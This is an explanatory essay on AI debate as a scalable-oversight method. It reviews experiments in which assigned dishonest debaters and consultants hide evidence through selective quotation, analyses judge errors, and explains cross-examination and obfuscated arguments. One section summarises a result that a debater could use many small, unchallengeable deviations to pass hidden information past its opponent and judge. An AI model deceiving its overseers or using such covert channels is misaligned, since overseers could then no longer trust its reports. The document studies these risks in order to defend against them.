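The participants' skill probably contributed. The 2022 writers were experienced but weren't competitive debaters, and the first set of judges earned 15 cents a question plus 40 cents for a correct answer, while Khan and colleagues paid their judges 35 dollars an hour. However, the null result in the two-turn experiment is hard to explain by low effort from judges or weak arguments. Its judges were selected and had plenty of time, and the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

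That leaves access to the story, which I would expect to matter most if the report allowed a bet.

Judges can ignore the debaters if they can search the text themselves, but otherwise they have to work with what the debaters provide. The comparison conditions also differ, since the 2022 experiments compared excerpts plus arguments with excerpts alone, and the later ones compared two advisers with one. Both sets of results could therefore be true.

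Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues tested human judges with quotations and no arguments. People who can't see the story may therefore do as well, or better, with only a few well-chosen quotations from each side. GPT-4-Turbo did better that way as the judge.

The two later experiments also gave conflicting results for AI debaters. Debate had no advantage over consultancy with GPT-4 in the summer of 2023, but it had a clear one with GPT-4-Turbo that winter. The better model may not be the reason, because debate also beat consultancy in the first of Khan and colleagues' preliminary experiments, which used GPT-4 with no selection among drafts. Across the preliminary experiments, judges of static debates were right between 86% and 92% of the time. Different prompts and judges may explain some of the conflict, and so may chance. The earlier comparison included only 87 debates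 and 76 consultancies, so its margin of error is roughly 12 points in either direction, and it can't rule out an advantage for debate as large as the one with human debaters.

### How solid is the ten-point gap?

Michael and colleagues ran their conditions at different times. They began debates in February 2023, devised consultancy in June, and added the AI debaters in July, while participants joined and left. This could have biased the comparison in either direction. By the summer the judges had more experience of the task, which should have helped their accuracy in consultancy, but they had practised judging debates for months and were still learning how to question a consultant.

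The researchers checked whether a change in the mix of judges could have produced the gap. After they allowed for differences in skill between judges, the gap was still significant, but only just (p = 0.0487). A few different verdicts would have pushed the p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05. The judges did differ a lot, and the best two got all 36 of their human debates right. Six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team, so some of the judges knew what the experiment was meant to test.

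Khan and colleagues avoided the timing problem by rotating the conditions among their judges, so that the same questions appeared in debates and consultancies over the same weeks. However, their 953 judgements covered only 47 questions, about 20 judgements for each. This is a weakness because 20 people judging one unusually easy question reveal less than 20 people judging different questions. The preliminary experiments are reassuring because they used other questions and debate outperformed consultancy in every comparison.

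Two teams found a ten-point gap with different debaters, judges and questions. Their agreement is better evidence than either p-value, although both teams drew on the same collection of science-fiction stories.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Debaters and consultants both had verified quotations in these experiments, so the gap between debate and consultancy measures the value of having an opponent, not of the quotations.

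An opponent helps partly by letting the judge hear both sides. Double consultancy does this too, but without rebuttals. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with double consultancy, using their trained debater and a model judge. On easier questions, the judge was right 82.5% of the time with debate, 82.2% with double consultancy and 73.5% with a single consultant. On harder questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage over a single consultant on the easier questions and more than half of it on the harder ones. If human judges behave similarly, much of the ten-point gap comes from hearing both sides rather than from rebuttal.

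The comparison also depends heavily on how often the consultant is wrong, and few people would choose an adviser who is wrong half of the time. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were right in 60% of sessions with dishonest human consultants. Their overall accuracy was 74%, which implies about 88% accuracy with honest consultants if the sessions were evenly split. If judges had behaved the same way with a consultant who was honest more often, consultancy would have matched debate's 84% accuracy once the consultant was honest about 86% of the time. Judges who knew that their consultant was usually honest would presumably trust it more, which would change the break-even point.

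However, there is a good reason for the even split. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge who always agrees scores 90%, and the experiment measures the adviser's honesty instead of the judge's ability to detect dishonesty. Researchers study debate for cases where nobody knows how often the adviser is right.

One alternative is to let the adviser choose which answer to argue for. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites Fabien Roger's post *Open consultancy* (2024), which discusses this approach for untrusted AI systems. It is closer to how people use an assistant, but the result depends on which answers the model tends to choose. A model that usually chooses the correct answer would make a single adviser look safe, and the experiment would reveal little about a model that doesn't.

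## Did an opposing debater expose evidence that was quoted selectively?

Opposing debaters exposed selective quotations, and they probably caught more of them than judges did alone, but the two main experiments don't show what share they caught. The error analyses by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues cover only incorrect judgements. To find out how often an opponent catches an omission, someone would also have to check the correct judgements for passages that one side had left out.

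Software that only matches words can't detect omissions. To detect the one in the lighthouse story, a program would have to use the question, find the sentence about the supply boat, and determine that it changes the answer. Such a program could answer the question by itself, so the debate would be unnecessary.

### What a judge can learn from silence

Suppose a judge with a single consultant asks whether anything in the story counts against the consultant's answer. An honest consultant with nothing to hide and a dishonest one hiding the supply boat both say no. If both kinds of consultant always give the same reply, the judge learns nothing from it, and a judge who started at 50% should stay there.

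In feedback sessions, participants in the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues noted that when a judge asks for evidence for the other answer, a dishonest consultant can say that the story contains none. If the judge gets suspicious, the consultant can pretend to be helpful. The judges agreed that human consultancies felt considerably harder than human debates, because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying or hiding something.

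With an opponent in the room, silence means more. Say the judge has read the verified quotation about the tank and thinks there is an even chance that the story contains a line that undoes it. The opponent would notice and quote such a line four times out of five, but says nothing. The chance that the line exists is now

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

If the opponent would notice selective quotation only half of the time, its silence lowers the chance that a quotation is selective only to one in three. So a judge who treats silence as strong evidence that a quotation is fair is assuming that the opponent would usually notice if it weren't.

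Human consultants quoted 402 new characters per round, while two human debaters together quoted 362. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants need to quote more because a judge has no reason to believe their unsupported claims. A debater's claim, even without a quotation, becomes more credible when the opponent fails to refute it.

### What a debater gains by exposing an omission

Michael and colleagues scored each debater with the formula

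$$S = \log_2(p),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gives to that debater's answer. The best possible score is 0. The experimenters ranked participants by their average scores, with separate leaderboards for honest debaters, dishonest debaters and judges.

Suppose the judge in the lighthouse story has seen the line about the tank and assigns a probability of 0.3 to the true answer, that Ines was hiding the harbour. The honest debater then quotes the sentence about the supply boat, and the judge raises the probability to 0.8.

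| | Probability of the true answer | Honest debater's score | Dishonest debater's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the debate ends before the boat comes up | 0.3 | −1.74 | −0.51 |
| If it ends afterwards | 0.8 | −0.32 | −2.32 |

The honest debater gains 1.42 points by quoting the missing sentence, and the opponent loses 1.81. The honest debater can also tell when a correction is urgent, because both debaters can see the probability the judge reports every round.

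Under this rule, the honest debater and the judge have nearly the same incentive. The judge's score is also the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to the correct answer, minus the small penalty for extra rounds. Evidence that moves the judge towards the correct answer therefore raises both scores equally.

An honest debater who is already well ahead has little incentive to look for further omissions, because raising the judge's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.14 to its score.

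Leaving something out is a gamble for the dishonest debater. Suppose a safer argument that doesn't depend on hiding the boat would persuade the judge to give the wrong answer a probability of 0.4, for a score of −1.32. Hiding the boat scores −0.51 if it works and −2.32 if the opponent exposes it. With these invented numbers, hiding the boat is the better choice if the chance of exposure is below about 45%. A mediocre opponent may therefore catch many omissions without deterring them.

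The score depends only on the judge's final probability, so a debater who persuades the judge with a joke scores the same as one who does it by finding the missing sentence. An honest debater may therefore benefit from saying something false, and Michael and colleagues report at least one case in which an honest debater deliberately lied for this reason.

Exposing a selective quotation may have brought some extra reward, because judges typically turned hard against a debater they caught in an obvious lie, even without instructions to punish lying heavily. But a debater who left out the supply boat hasn't told an obvious lie, and can say there was no room for it.

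An experimenter could reward debaters separately for exposing selective quotation, but Michael and colleagues didn't, and Khan and colleagues selected arguments by how persuasive another model rated them. A separate reward would need a referee who had read the story and could decide which omissions mattered. Michael and colleagues' feedback forms could have been a starting point, since debaters used them after each debate to rate how accurately each side had represented the story and how well each had used the available evidence. But the reward might also encourage debaters to complain about trivial omissions, using up space they need for their own case.

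### One question, with and without an opponent

Michael and colleagues published transcripts of several sessions on one question about "The Cool War", a story in which the Russian agent Pashkov sells arms to two Cubans. In one debate, the honest debater exposed what the dishonest debater had left out, but in a consultancy on the same question, the judge never found it. The researchers say they cherry-picked the published transcripts, so these two show how an omission can be exposed or missed, but not how often either happens.

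The debate lasted three rounds. The dishonest debater relied on Pashkov's remark about disturbances near the United States. The honest debater quoted a later passage in which the police have arrested the Cubans with a cache of arms, and the Cubans blame "a fat little Russian" for framing them. The judge missed the reference to arms and moved to 70% confidence in the wrong answer.

The honest debater pointed out the mistake in the next round and identified the fat little Russian as Pashkov by quoting his description of himself as "short and fat". The judge moved to 60% for the right answer but asked how the framing had worked. The honest debater then quoted the sentence in which Pashkov drops the Cubans' invoice on the front seat of a stolen car, and pointed out that all of this happens after the conversation the opponent had been quoting.

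In the same round, the dishonest debater gave the judge a longer extract from the sale, which the judge had requested twice. The extract showed Pashkov slipping the invoice into his pocket, which was the other half of the honest debater's explanation. The judge noticed that the honest debater's evidence came later in the story and that the opponent hadn't disputed any of it, and ended up assigning 99% to the right answer. Under the scoring rule, the honest debater got −0.01 and the dishonest debater −6.64.

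In the consultancy, the consultant argued for the wrong answer over eleven turns and copied out the passage in which Pashkov pockets the invoice, though without the yellow highlighting that marked a verified quotation. The judge had no way to know the invoice mattered, because it becomes important only when it turns up in the stolen car.

The judge asked what evidence someone arguing for the scapegoat answer would use. The consultant replied that the Cubans are arrested near the end and began to quote the passage. The verified quotation stopped partway through the sentence about the cache of arms. The consultant finished the sentence in unverified text, said the quotation limit had run out, and offered to verify the rest on the next turn. The Cubans' complaint that a Russian had framed them comes within the next fifty words of the passage.

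Neither the consultant nor the judge went back to the arrest, which the consultant had already dismissed as something the other side would have to "spin". The judge asked for a summary of the plot, then the first 500 characters of the story, then the last 500. None of these mentioned the stolen car. In the end, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence and wrote that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

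The judge was right to be suspicious, which kept the final probability low but didn't help the judge choose an answer. An opponent who had read the story could have settled the question by quoting the next line.

The consultant may also really have run out of space and then forgotten. The transcript doesn't show whether this happened, and it makes no difference for the judge.

GPT-4 debated the same question and was much worse at hiding evidence. After the judge asked both sides for a summary with quotations, the copy defending the wrong answer quoted the line about the invoice in the stolen car. It then tried to argue that framing the Cubans was another way to cause trouble near the United States. The honest copy quoted the same line but didn't explain it nearly as well as the human had. After seven rounds, the judge complained that the debate was going in circles and chose the right answer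 with only 65% confidence.

Khan and colleagues saw a similar weakness in their models from 2023 and early 2024, which often conceded when they had to argue for the wrong answer, so the researchers rewrote the prompts to reduce this. A model that reveals the evidence against its own case is easier to oppose, so results with these models may overstate how well an opponent would do against one that conceals evidence competently.

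### What went wrong when judges chose the wrong answer

Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong judgement and tagged each with one or more of fifteen problems. These are the six most common.

| Problem | Share of wrong consultancies | Share of wrong debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | Doesn't apply |
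| Honest side didn't present important evidence when needed | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest side played to a false intuition of the judge's | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Honest debater didn't respond to the opponent | 0% | 21% |

These percentages are shares of the judge's errors, not detection rates, so the 46% doesn't mean that honest debaters missed 46% of omissions. Suppose the dishonest debater hides a decisive passage in each of 100 debates, and the honest debater exposes it in 90 of them. If the judge gets those 90 right and the other ten wrong, missing evidence explains all the errors, even though the honest debater caught 90% of the omissions.

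The tags also overlap. If a judge stopped after one round partly because the honest debater failed to quote the best line, the researchers would tag both problems. Across all fifteen tags, the percentages for debates add up to 242%, an average of about 2.4 tags for each wrong judgement.

The percentages come from small samples. They are consistent with 25 wrong consultancies and 24 wrong debates, so the 52% is 13 consultancies and the 46% is 11 debates. If the researchers had tagged two debates differently, the 46% could have been 38% or 54%.

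A fairer comparison is the share of all sessions in which important evidence stayed hidden and the judge was wrong. This happened in 18 of 96 consultancies (19%) and 11 of 154 debates (7%). In 13 of the 18 consultancies, the judge couldn't get the evidence from a dishonest consultant, and in the other five, an honest consultant failed to present it. These figures leave out sessions in which evidence stayed hidden but the judge chose correctly. They suggest that having an opponent made missing evidence less likely to lead to a wrong answer, which is also how Michael and colleagues read their data.

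Hindsight could have affected the tagging. The four researchers credited with the error analysis had all taken part in the experiment as debaters or judges, and they knew the correct answer when they tagged each session. Someone who already knows that the invoice solves the puzzle can easily say that the honest debater should have quoted it sooner.

### Why honest debaters missed things

Honest debaters didn't always quote the decisive line, even though they had read the story and wanted to win, perhaps because they knew the story too well. In early trials, Michael and colleagues let the debaters decide when to stop. The debates often ended too soon because the honest debater overestimated how strong the argument looked to someone who hadn't read the story. The researchers call this a possible case of the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining not knowing something. They then let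 the judge decide when to stop.

Judges sometimes stopped the debate before either debater could reply to the other. Both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's, so neither could point out an omission in the other's case until the second round. A judge who stopped after one round had only two speeches with no rebuttal, much like the judges in the single-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues.

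In one published transcript, the debaters argued about "The Avenger", a story that opens just after the narrator, Robert, has killed a man called Peter. The question was what the reader can finally understand about this scene. The honest debater had to argue that Robert is torn between logic and emotion, and quoted a line from the opening in which a tear runs down his cheek. The dishonest debater, who had to argue that cold logic has won him over completely, quoted Robert calling himself "a being of logic", then joined several short fragments to make him say that he doesn't comprehend hate, fear, joy and love.

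Each fragment was marked as a verified quotation, but words were missing between the fragments. The order of events was also open to challenge. By the dishonest debater's own account, the story goes back in time after the opening, so Robert may well have made his speech about logic before he shed the tear. Before the honest debater could point this out, the judge, who doubted that there was anything more to come, gave the right answer a probability of 0.3 and ended the debate. The honest debater's score was −1.74.

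The scoring rule should have discouraged judges from stopping early, since another round lowered their score by only 0.05 points. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges were put off by the time and effort of judging another round, which the rule ignored. In another 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge changed sides and stopped immediately, so nobody could answer the new line of reasoning. The researchers suggest making judges wait for one more round after the opening statements or after a change of mind.

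Partly because of this finding, Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds to avoid early stopping. With GPT-4-Turbo as the debater, missing evidence was again the most common cause of error. In 74% of the wrong consultancy judgements, the judge had failed to get key quotations from a dishonest consultant. In 67% of the wrong debate judgements, the honest debater had argued weakly, usually because it had chosen poor quotations.

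These are shares of errors that the researchers classified by hand, so they don't measure how often GPT-4-Turbo exposed an omission. But they suggest that judge impatience doesn't fully explain the failures in debate, because these judges couldn't stop early and the honest debater always had two chances to reply.

Khan and colleagues also attribute 26% of debate errors to answers that are hard to demonstrate with quotations. Suppose the question in the lighthouse story was whether Ines trusts her brother, and the best evidence that she doesn't is that she never tells him anything important. The dishonest debater can quote the one passage where she asks for his help. The honest debater can't quote something that never happens in the story. A longer quotation limit wouldn't solve this unless it let the judge read most of the story.

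Michael and colleagues expect the errors in debate to become rarer as debaters improve, because a better honest debater would find the right line more often. They expect the errors in consultancy to become more common, because a better dishonest consultant would hide more. But a better dishonest debater would also choose omissions that are harder to notice, and the researchers acknowledge that their human debaters may not have found the best dishonest strategies. We can't tell from the error counts which side would improve faster.

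### When the judge has seen both sides of the evidence

Exposing an omission helps only if the judge weighs the new evidence properly. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the debates that human judges decided wrongly, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. Recent work suggests that model judges have a related weakness.

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four models claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, along with all the evidence its annotators had collected. The models could rule that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted, or was insufficient. On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, they ruled for one side between 21.3% and 48.0% of the time, even though their instructions described the "conflicting" verdict in detail and gave three examples of its use. With neutral instructions, the rate was around 60%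 for all four.

One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refuted this for healthy people, but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. An earlier panel of three models ruled that the evidence refuted the claim, with an average confidence of 96%.

The models may have ruled for one side despite identifying evidence for the other. In a further test, Xu had each model list the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. GPT-5.6 Terra still ruled for one side on 27 of the conflicting claims, and in 18 of those cases its own list included evidence against the ruling. The same was true of 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33 rulings for one side. The shares were lower for the two models with openly available weights, gpt-oss-120b (27 of 58) and Mistral Small 4 (13 of 37).

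Each model judged alone with all the evidence, and no opponent explained why the counter-evidence mattered, so the experiment didn't test debate. The "conflicting" labels come from the dataset, and Xu didn't complete the planned human check of them. The models also gave one-sided rulings about as often when the evidence was insufficient as when it conflicted, so the cause may be a general tendency to give definite verdicts rather than a habit of ignoring counter-evidence.

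A debate judge has to choose one of two answers, so choosing a side on mixed evidence isn't a mistake in itself, but being too confident in that choice would be. The earlier panel's results are discouraging because its average confidence was 90% when it wrongly ruled for one side of a conflicting claim, close to the 93% when it ruled correctly on a one-sided claim. If a model judge in a debate behaved the same way, its stated confidence might barely change after an opponent pointed out the supply boat.

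Human judges also bring prior opinions. Michael and colleagues chose questions on which the judges had no strong view, so they didn't test whether exposing an omission would change the mind of someone who already favoured the wrong answer. They recommend testing and training human judges on hard questions that exploit cognitive biases, or on which judges start with strong but mistaken beliefs.

### True evidence, chosen for another purpose

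An opponent has a reason to expose an omission if the omission affects the answer. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) consider a debater that makes only true claims and leads the judge to the right answer, but chooses its evidence to influence what the judge learns about something else.

In the lighthouse story, the honest debater could win by quoting either the line about the eleven sails or a longer extract that mentions the sails and happens to show Ines's brother asleep on watch. The judge reaches the right answer about the lamp either way, but the longer extract also makes the judge think the brother is unreliable, even if he is dependable in the rest of the story. Under a rule that scores only the judge's answer about the lamp, the opponent gains nothing by defending the brother.

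Holland and colleagues describe the problem with two quantities. $\Phi$ measures success at the official task, such as winning the debate, and $\Psi$ measures success at a hidden aim. The debater maximises the expected value of

$$\Phi + \lambda\Psi,$$

where $\lambda$ is the importance of the hidden aim, while keeping the expected value of $\Phi$ at or above a minimum $\gamma$. If many different arguments would win, the debater can choose the one that best serves the hidden aim at little or no cost.

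In their worked case, the hidden aim is to pass on information about a fact $Q$ that is unrelated to the question. They measure this as the mutual information between $Q$ and what the judge sees, which is the number of bits by which the transcript reduces uncertainty about $Q$. In their idealised debate, a debater reports a long series of probabilities and the opponent can challenge any of them. The judge rejects a challenged report only if it differs from a sampled estimate by more than a set tolerance. A debater can therefore shift its reports slightly up or down, depending on $Q$, with little risk of losing.

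The information passed on in each round grows with the square of the shading. Halving the shading cuts the information per round to a quarter, but four times as many rounds make up the loss, until the transcript has revealed everything about $Q$. A long debate can therefore pass on a lot of information through deviations that are individually too small to challenge.

This is a mathematical result about an idealised protocol, and it doesn't show that current models behave this way. It also measures how much the transcript reveals about $Q$, not how far it misleads a judge. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also check for small deviations that persist over several rounds. This would limit how long a debater could keep slanting its reports slightly in one direction, but it would give the judge more work.

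## How is cross-examination between debaters meant to work?

A team at OpenAI designed cross-examination in 2019 to stop debaters from changing what a claim means whenever someone challenges it. Quoting a missing line can correct a selective quotation, but it doesn't help with this problem. In the team's version, a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved from earlier in the debate. The copy has no access to what happened later, so it can't adjust its answer to fit.

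### Why the debates about physics failed

Barnes and colleagues wanted a way for non-experts to get correct answers from experts. They had people debate questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

The team had also tried debates about a text that the judge could read only in short quotations, much like the later experiments on stories. They settled on physics partly because judges of physics debates have to cope with unfamiliar concepts as well as missing facts. They wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

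At first, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. These free-text debates didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest debater could often avoid giving a straight answer. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question and then asked a new one to try to take control of the debate.

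The team then structured the debates so that each debater supported an answer with two to four short claims and could object to the other debater's claims. If a debater refused to concede an objection, the next round could be about that objection alone. Over a few rounds, this was supposed to narrow the dispute to a claim small enough for the judge to assess.

An argument and its supporting claims had to fit into 250 characters, which is too short to define an unfamiliar concept precisely. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that $X$ is true and that $X$ implies $Y$, but $X$ can be read in two ways. $X_1$ is true but doesn't imply $Y$, while $X_2$ implies $Y$ but is false. The dishonest debater can claim to have meant $X_1$ if the honest debater denies $X$, and $X_2$ if the honest debater denies that $Y$ follows. The judge can't simply penalise vague claims, because the honest debater has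 the same limit and will be vague too.

### Questioning an earlier copy

The rules for cross-examination assume that the debaters are AI systems.

1. A debater chooses something the opponent wrote earlier and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. The experimenters create a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing that text. With a language model, they can do this by giving the model the transcript up to that point and nothing later.
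3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
4. The questioner can ask the same question a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to show to the judge.
5. The question and the chosen answer go into the transcript in place of an argument from the questioner.

The judge sees only the exchanges a debater chooses to show, so a debater can ask many questions without using up the judge's time.

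In an ordinary debate, the honest debater can ask whether $X$ means $X_1$ or $X_2$, but an opponent who has seen which part of the argument is under attack can choose the meaning that protects it. The saved copy of the opponent answers without that information. If it consistently answers $X_1$, the honest debater attacks the step from $X$ to $Y$, and if it consistently answers $X_2$, the honest debater attacks $X$ itself. If the answers vary, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

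The copy might also avoid giving a definite answer, for example by calling the question badly framed. The honest debater can keep that reply and show it to the judge if the opponent later relies on the claim. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the procedure.

Letting the questioner choose among ten answers is also risky for an honest debater. If an honest model answers carelessly one time in twenty, the chance of at least one careless answer in ten tries is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The dishonest debater can show the judge that answer and leave out the other nine. A judge would need to know how many times the questioner had asked before treating one odd answer as evidence of dishonesty.

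### One question about "between"

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. By the second round, the debaters are arguing about the primes up to 10. The honest debater correctly says there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and the dishonest debater says there are five.

In a version of this example, the dishonest debater supports the wrong total with two claims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two primes between 5 and 10. Both claims are true if "between" includes both ends, because the lower range then contains 2, 3 and 5 and the upper range contains 5 and 7. But adding the two counts together counts 5 twice.

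The table shows what happens under each meaning of "between".

| Ends that "between" includes | Three primes between 0 and 5? | Two primes between 5 and 10? | Do the two counts add up to the number of primes up to 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes (2, 3, 5) | Yes (5, 7) | No, 5 counts twice |
| Upper only | Yes (2, 3, 5) | No (only 7) | Yes |
| Lower only | No (only 2, 3) | Yes (5, 7) | Yes |
| Neither | No (only 2, 3) | No (only 7) | No, 5 is missing |

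The argument fails under every meaning of "between", but in different places. If the honest debater objects to the count for the upper range, the dishonest debater can say that "between" includes both ends. If the honest debater objects that the ranges overlap, the dishonest debater can say that "between" includes only the upper end.

In Barnes and colleagues' example, cross-examination lets the honest debater ask the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols <, > and =. The copy answers that the number must be greater than 5 and at most 10. The ranges no longer overlap, but the upper one contains only one prime. The honest debater objects to the count for that range, and the judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10. If the copy had included both 5 and 10, the honest debater would have objected to the total instead.

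The same method works on a real argument from the physics debates. The dishonest debater claimed that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but water would spill only if the combined displacement of the ice and air increased, which it doesn't. The honest debater can ask the copy whether "displacement" includes the air, then attack whichever step fails under that meaning. Without cross-examination, the honest debater had to explain the switch in meaning to the judge in a few words, which didn't work reliably.

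Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but they don't give figures for judge accuracy. In a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP, Barnes said that saving an earlier copy of a debater was one of the things that made their version of debate feel much more promising.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Irving and colleagues showed that debate with perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time. Debate can't settle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can find the winner by searching all possible debates one at a time, using only about as much memory as one transcript.

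Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination extends debate to NEXP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a machine can check step by step, though the proof may be exponentially long. Ordinary debate can handle a very long argument only if each intermediate stage is short enough to describe exactly to the judge, and cross-examination removes this limit.

Suppose a computation takes $2^n$ steps and the dishonest debater reports the wrong result. The honest debater asks for the state of the computation halfway through and then challenges the half that contains an error. Repeating this $n$ times leads to a single wrong step. For a computation of about a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds.

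But if each state is larger than the whole transcript, the dishonest debater can only describe it vaguely. The description may fit a huge number of exact states, some consistent with the half before it and others with the half after it. The debater can wait to see which half is attacked, then choose a state consistent with that half.

Cross-examination holds the dishonest debater to the answers it would have given at the start of the debate. The honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater from that point about any single bit of any state of the computation. If the copy would answer consistently, its answers describe one exact computation, and the honest debater can find the wrong step in it. The judge only has to read the few bits involved in that step. If the dishonest debater changes one of those bits to make the step look right, the honest debater can show that the copy gave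 a different answer.

Complexity theorists knew of a similar gain from interactive proofs, in which a fast checker questions very powerful provers who may lie. The checker can settle the problems in PSPACE with one prover, and those in NEXP with two provers who can't communicate with each other. Similarly, a saved copy is useful because it can't coordinate its answer with the opponent in the current debate.

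The result assumes that the debaters are copies of each other and have the same knowledge. There are too many bits for the honest debater to find the wrong step by asking about each one, so it has to predict what the saved copy would say and ask only about the bits that matter. Even two copies of the same model may fail to do this, because each could spend its effort on its own side of the case. One possible solution is to let both debaters use the same internal computations.

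The result also assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues knew this was unrealistic but hoped capable models would find shortcuts through very large problems.

Some recent theory uses "cross-examination" for a different procedure. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), one debater carries out a computation step by step, the other points to an alleged error, and a verifier checks that step, without anyone questioning a saved copy. The main result is that the number of checks needed for problems in PSPACE/poly, a slightly extended version of PSPACE, grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. This saves the judge time but doesn't extend debate to NEXP.

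### Two ways to approximate it with people

Nobody can save an earlier copy of a person, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes for debates between humans.

One method of cross-examination is called good-faith backtracking. If a debater gets an unexpected answer to a cross-examination question, the debate returns to the round the question was about. The opponent confirms the answer, and the debaters continue from there, with the questioner free to attack a different claim. If they finish a debate without backtracking, each must have been able to predict the other's answers to the questions they wanted to use, which has the same effect as committing to the answers in advance. The method only works if both debaters act in good faith, because a debater who is losing could keep backtracking to prevent the debate from ending.

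The other substitute uses teams of two. Suppose Ann is debating Ben, and their partners wait outside. Ann and Ben can write notes explaining what they mean that they can both read but the judge can't. If Ann suspects that Ben has changed an answer because of something that happened later, she can challenge it. Ben's partner then reads the debate and the notes only up to the claim Ann asked about, and answers the same question. Ann's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which one came from Ben's partner. If the guess is right, Ann's team wins.

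If Ben has been consistent, the two answers should look alike, and Ann's partner can only guess which is which. But if he has been changing his meaning, his answer should fit the later debate suspiciously well.

Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this method and expected it to need changes. A commenter on their write-up pointed out that a blind guess wins half the time. A debater with less than a 50% chance of winning should therefore challenge an answer even if nothing is wrong with it.

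Another commenter suggested asking a yes-or-no question and letting the questioner win if the opponent and the partner disagree. This removes the guess, but the commenter noted that the questioner could ask something obscure, even unrelated to the debate, that two honest people might well answer differently. Another problem, raised in a further comment, is that the partners could agree to answer "yes" to everything.

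*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a simpler version without the guessing. The partner sees the debate up to the original claim and then answers the cross-examination questions directly. This gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what their claims mean.

### Can a debater misuse the questions?

Abstruse questions could also be a problem with saved copies of a language model, because an honest model may give two different answers to a strange hypothetical question, especially if it is asked ten times. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, and to rule against a debater if they found compelling evidence of lying. A judge who applied this rule too readily could punish the honest debater for a harmless inconsistency. The judge would have to decide whether the inconsistency affects the answer, which may be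 difficult without understanding the subject.

Barnes and colleagues also worried that cross-examination might give the dishonest debater new ways to delay the debate or confuse the judge. The dishonest debater may not need to win, because a draw is better than a loss.

They also think the game may have no equilibrium, which would be a pair of strategies where neither debater would gain by changing its own. The dishonest debater does best if its answers match those of its saved copies but the opponent can't predict them, which is difficult because the opponent is also a copy.

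Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Both members of a team have to make the same move or they lose, and they can't agree on a move in secret. If they can work out that they should both play rock, the other team can work it out too and play paper. But if each chooses at random, they match only a third of the time. Barnes and colleagues worry that training AI systems on such a game could lead to strange or unstable behaviour.

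### When nobody knows where the mistake is

Cross-examination doesn't help an honest debater who understands every claim but doesn't know which one is false, even if the answers are perfect. Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater, she could argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

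In what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are false, and neither debater knows which ones. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

Their simplest illustration is a very large number that a quick test shows isn't prime, although neither debater can find its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that there is no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. Cross-examination doesn't expose a contradiction, because the saved copy can give the same answers every time. (Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this particular argument,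 and expect more trouble from the physics ones.)

A dishonest debater's general recipe for defending a false statement $F$ is to choose a statement $A$ that seems about 50% likely to be true, then claim both that $A$ is true and that $A$ implies $F$. One of these claims must be false, because a true statement cannot imply a false one, but neither debater knows which.

The debater can support each claim with another pair made in the same way. After ten rounds, the full argument contains 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. An honest debater who must choose each branch at random reaches the false claim in one debate out of 1,024.

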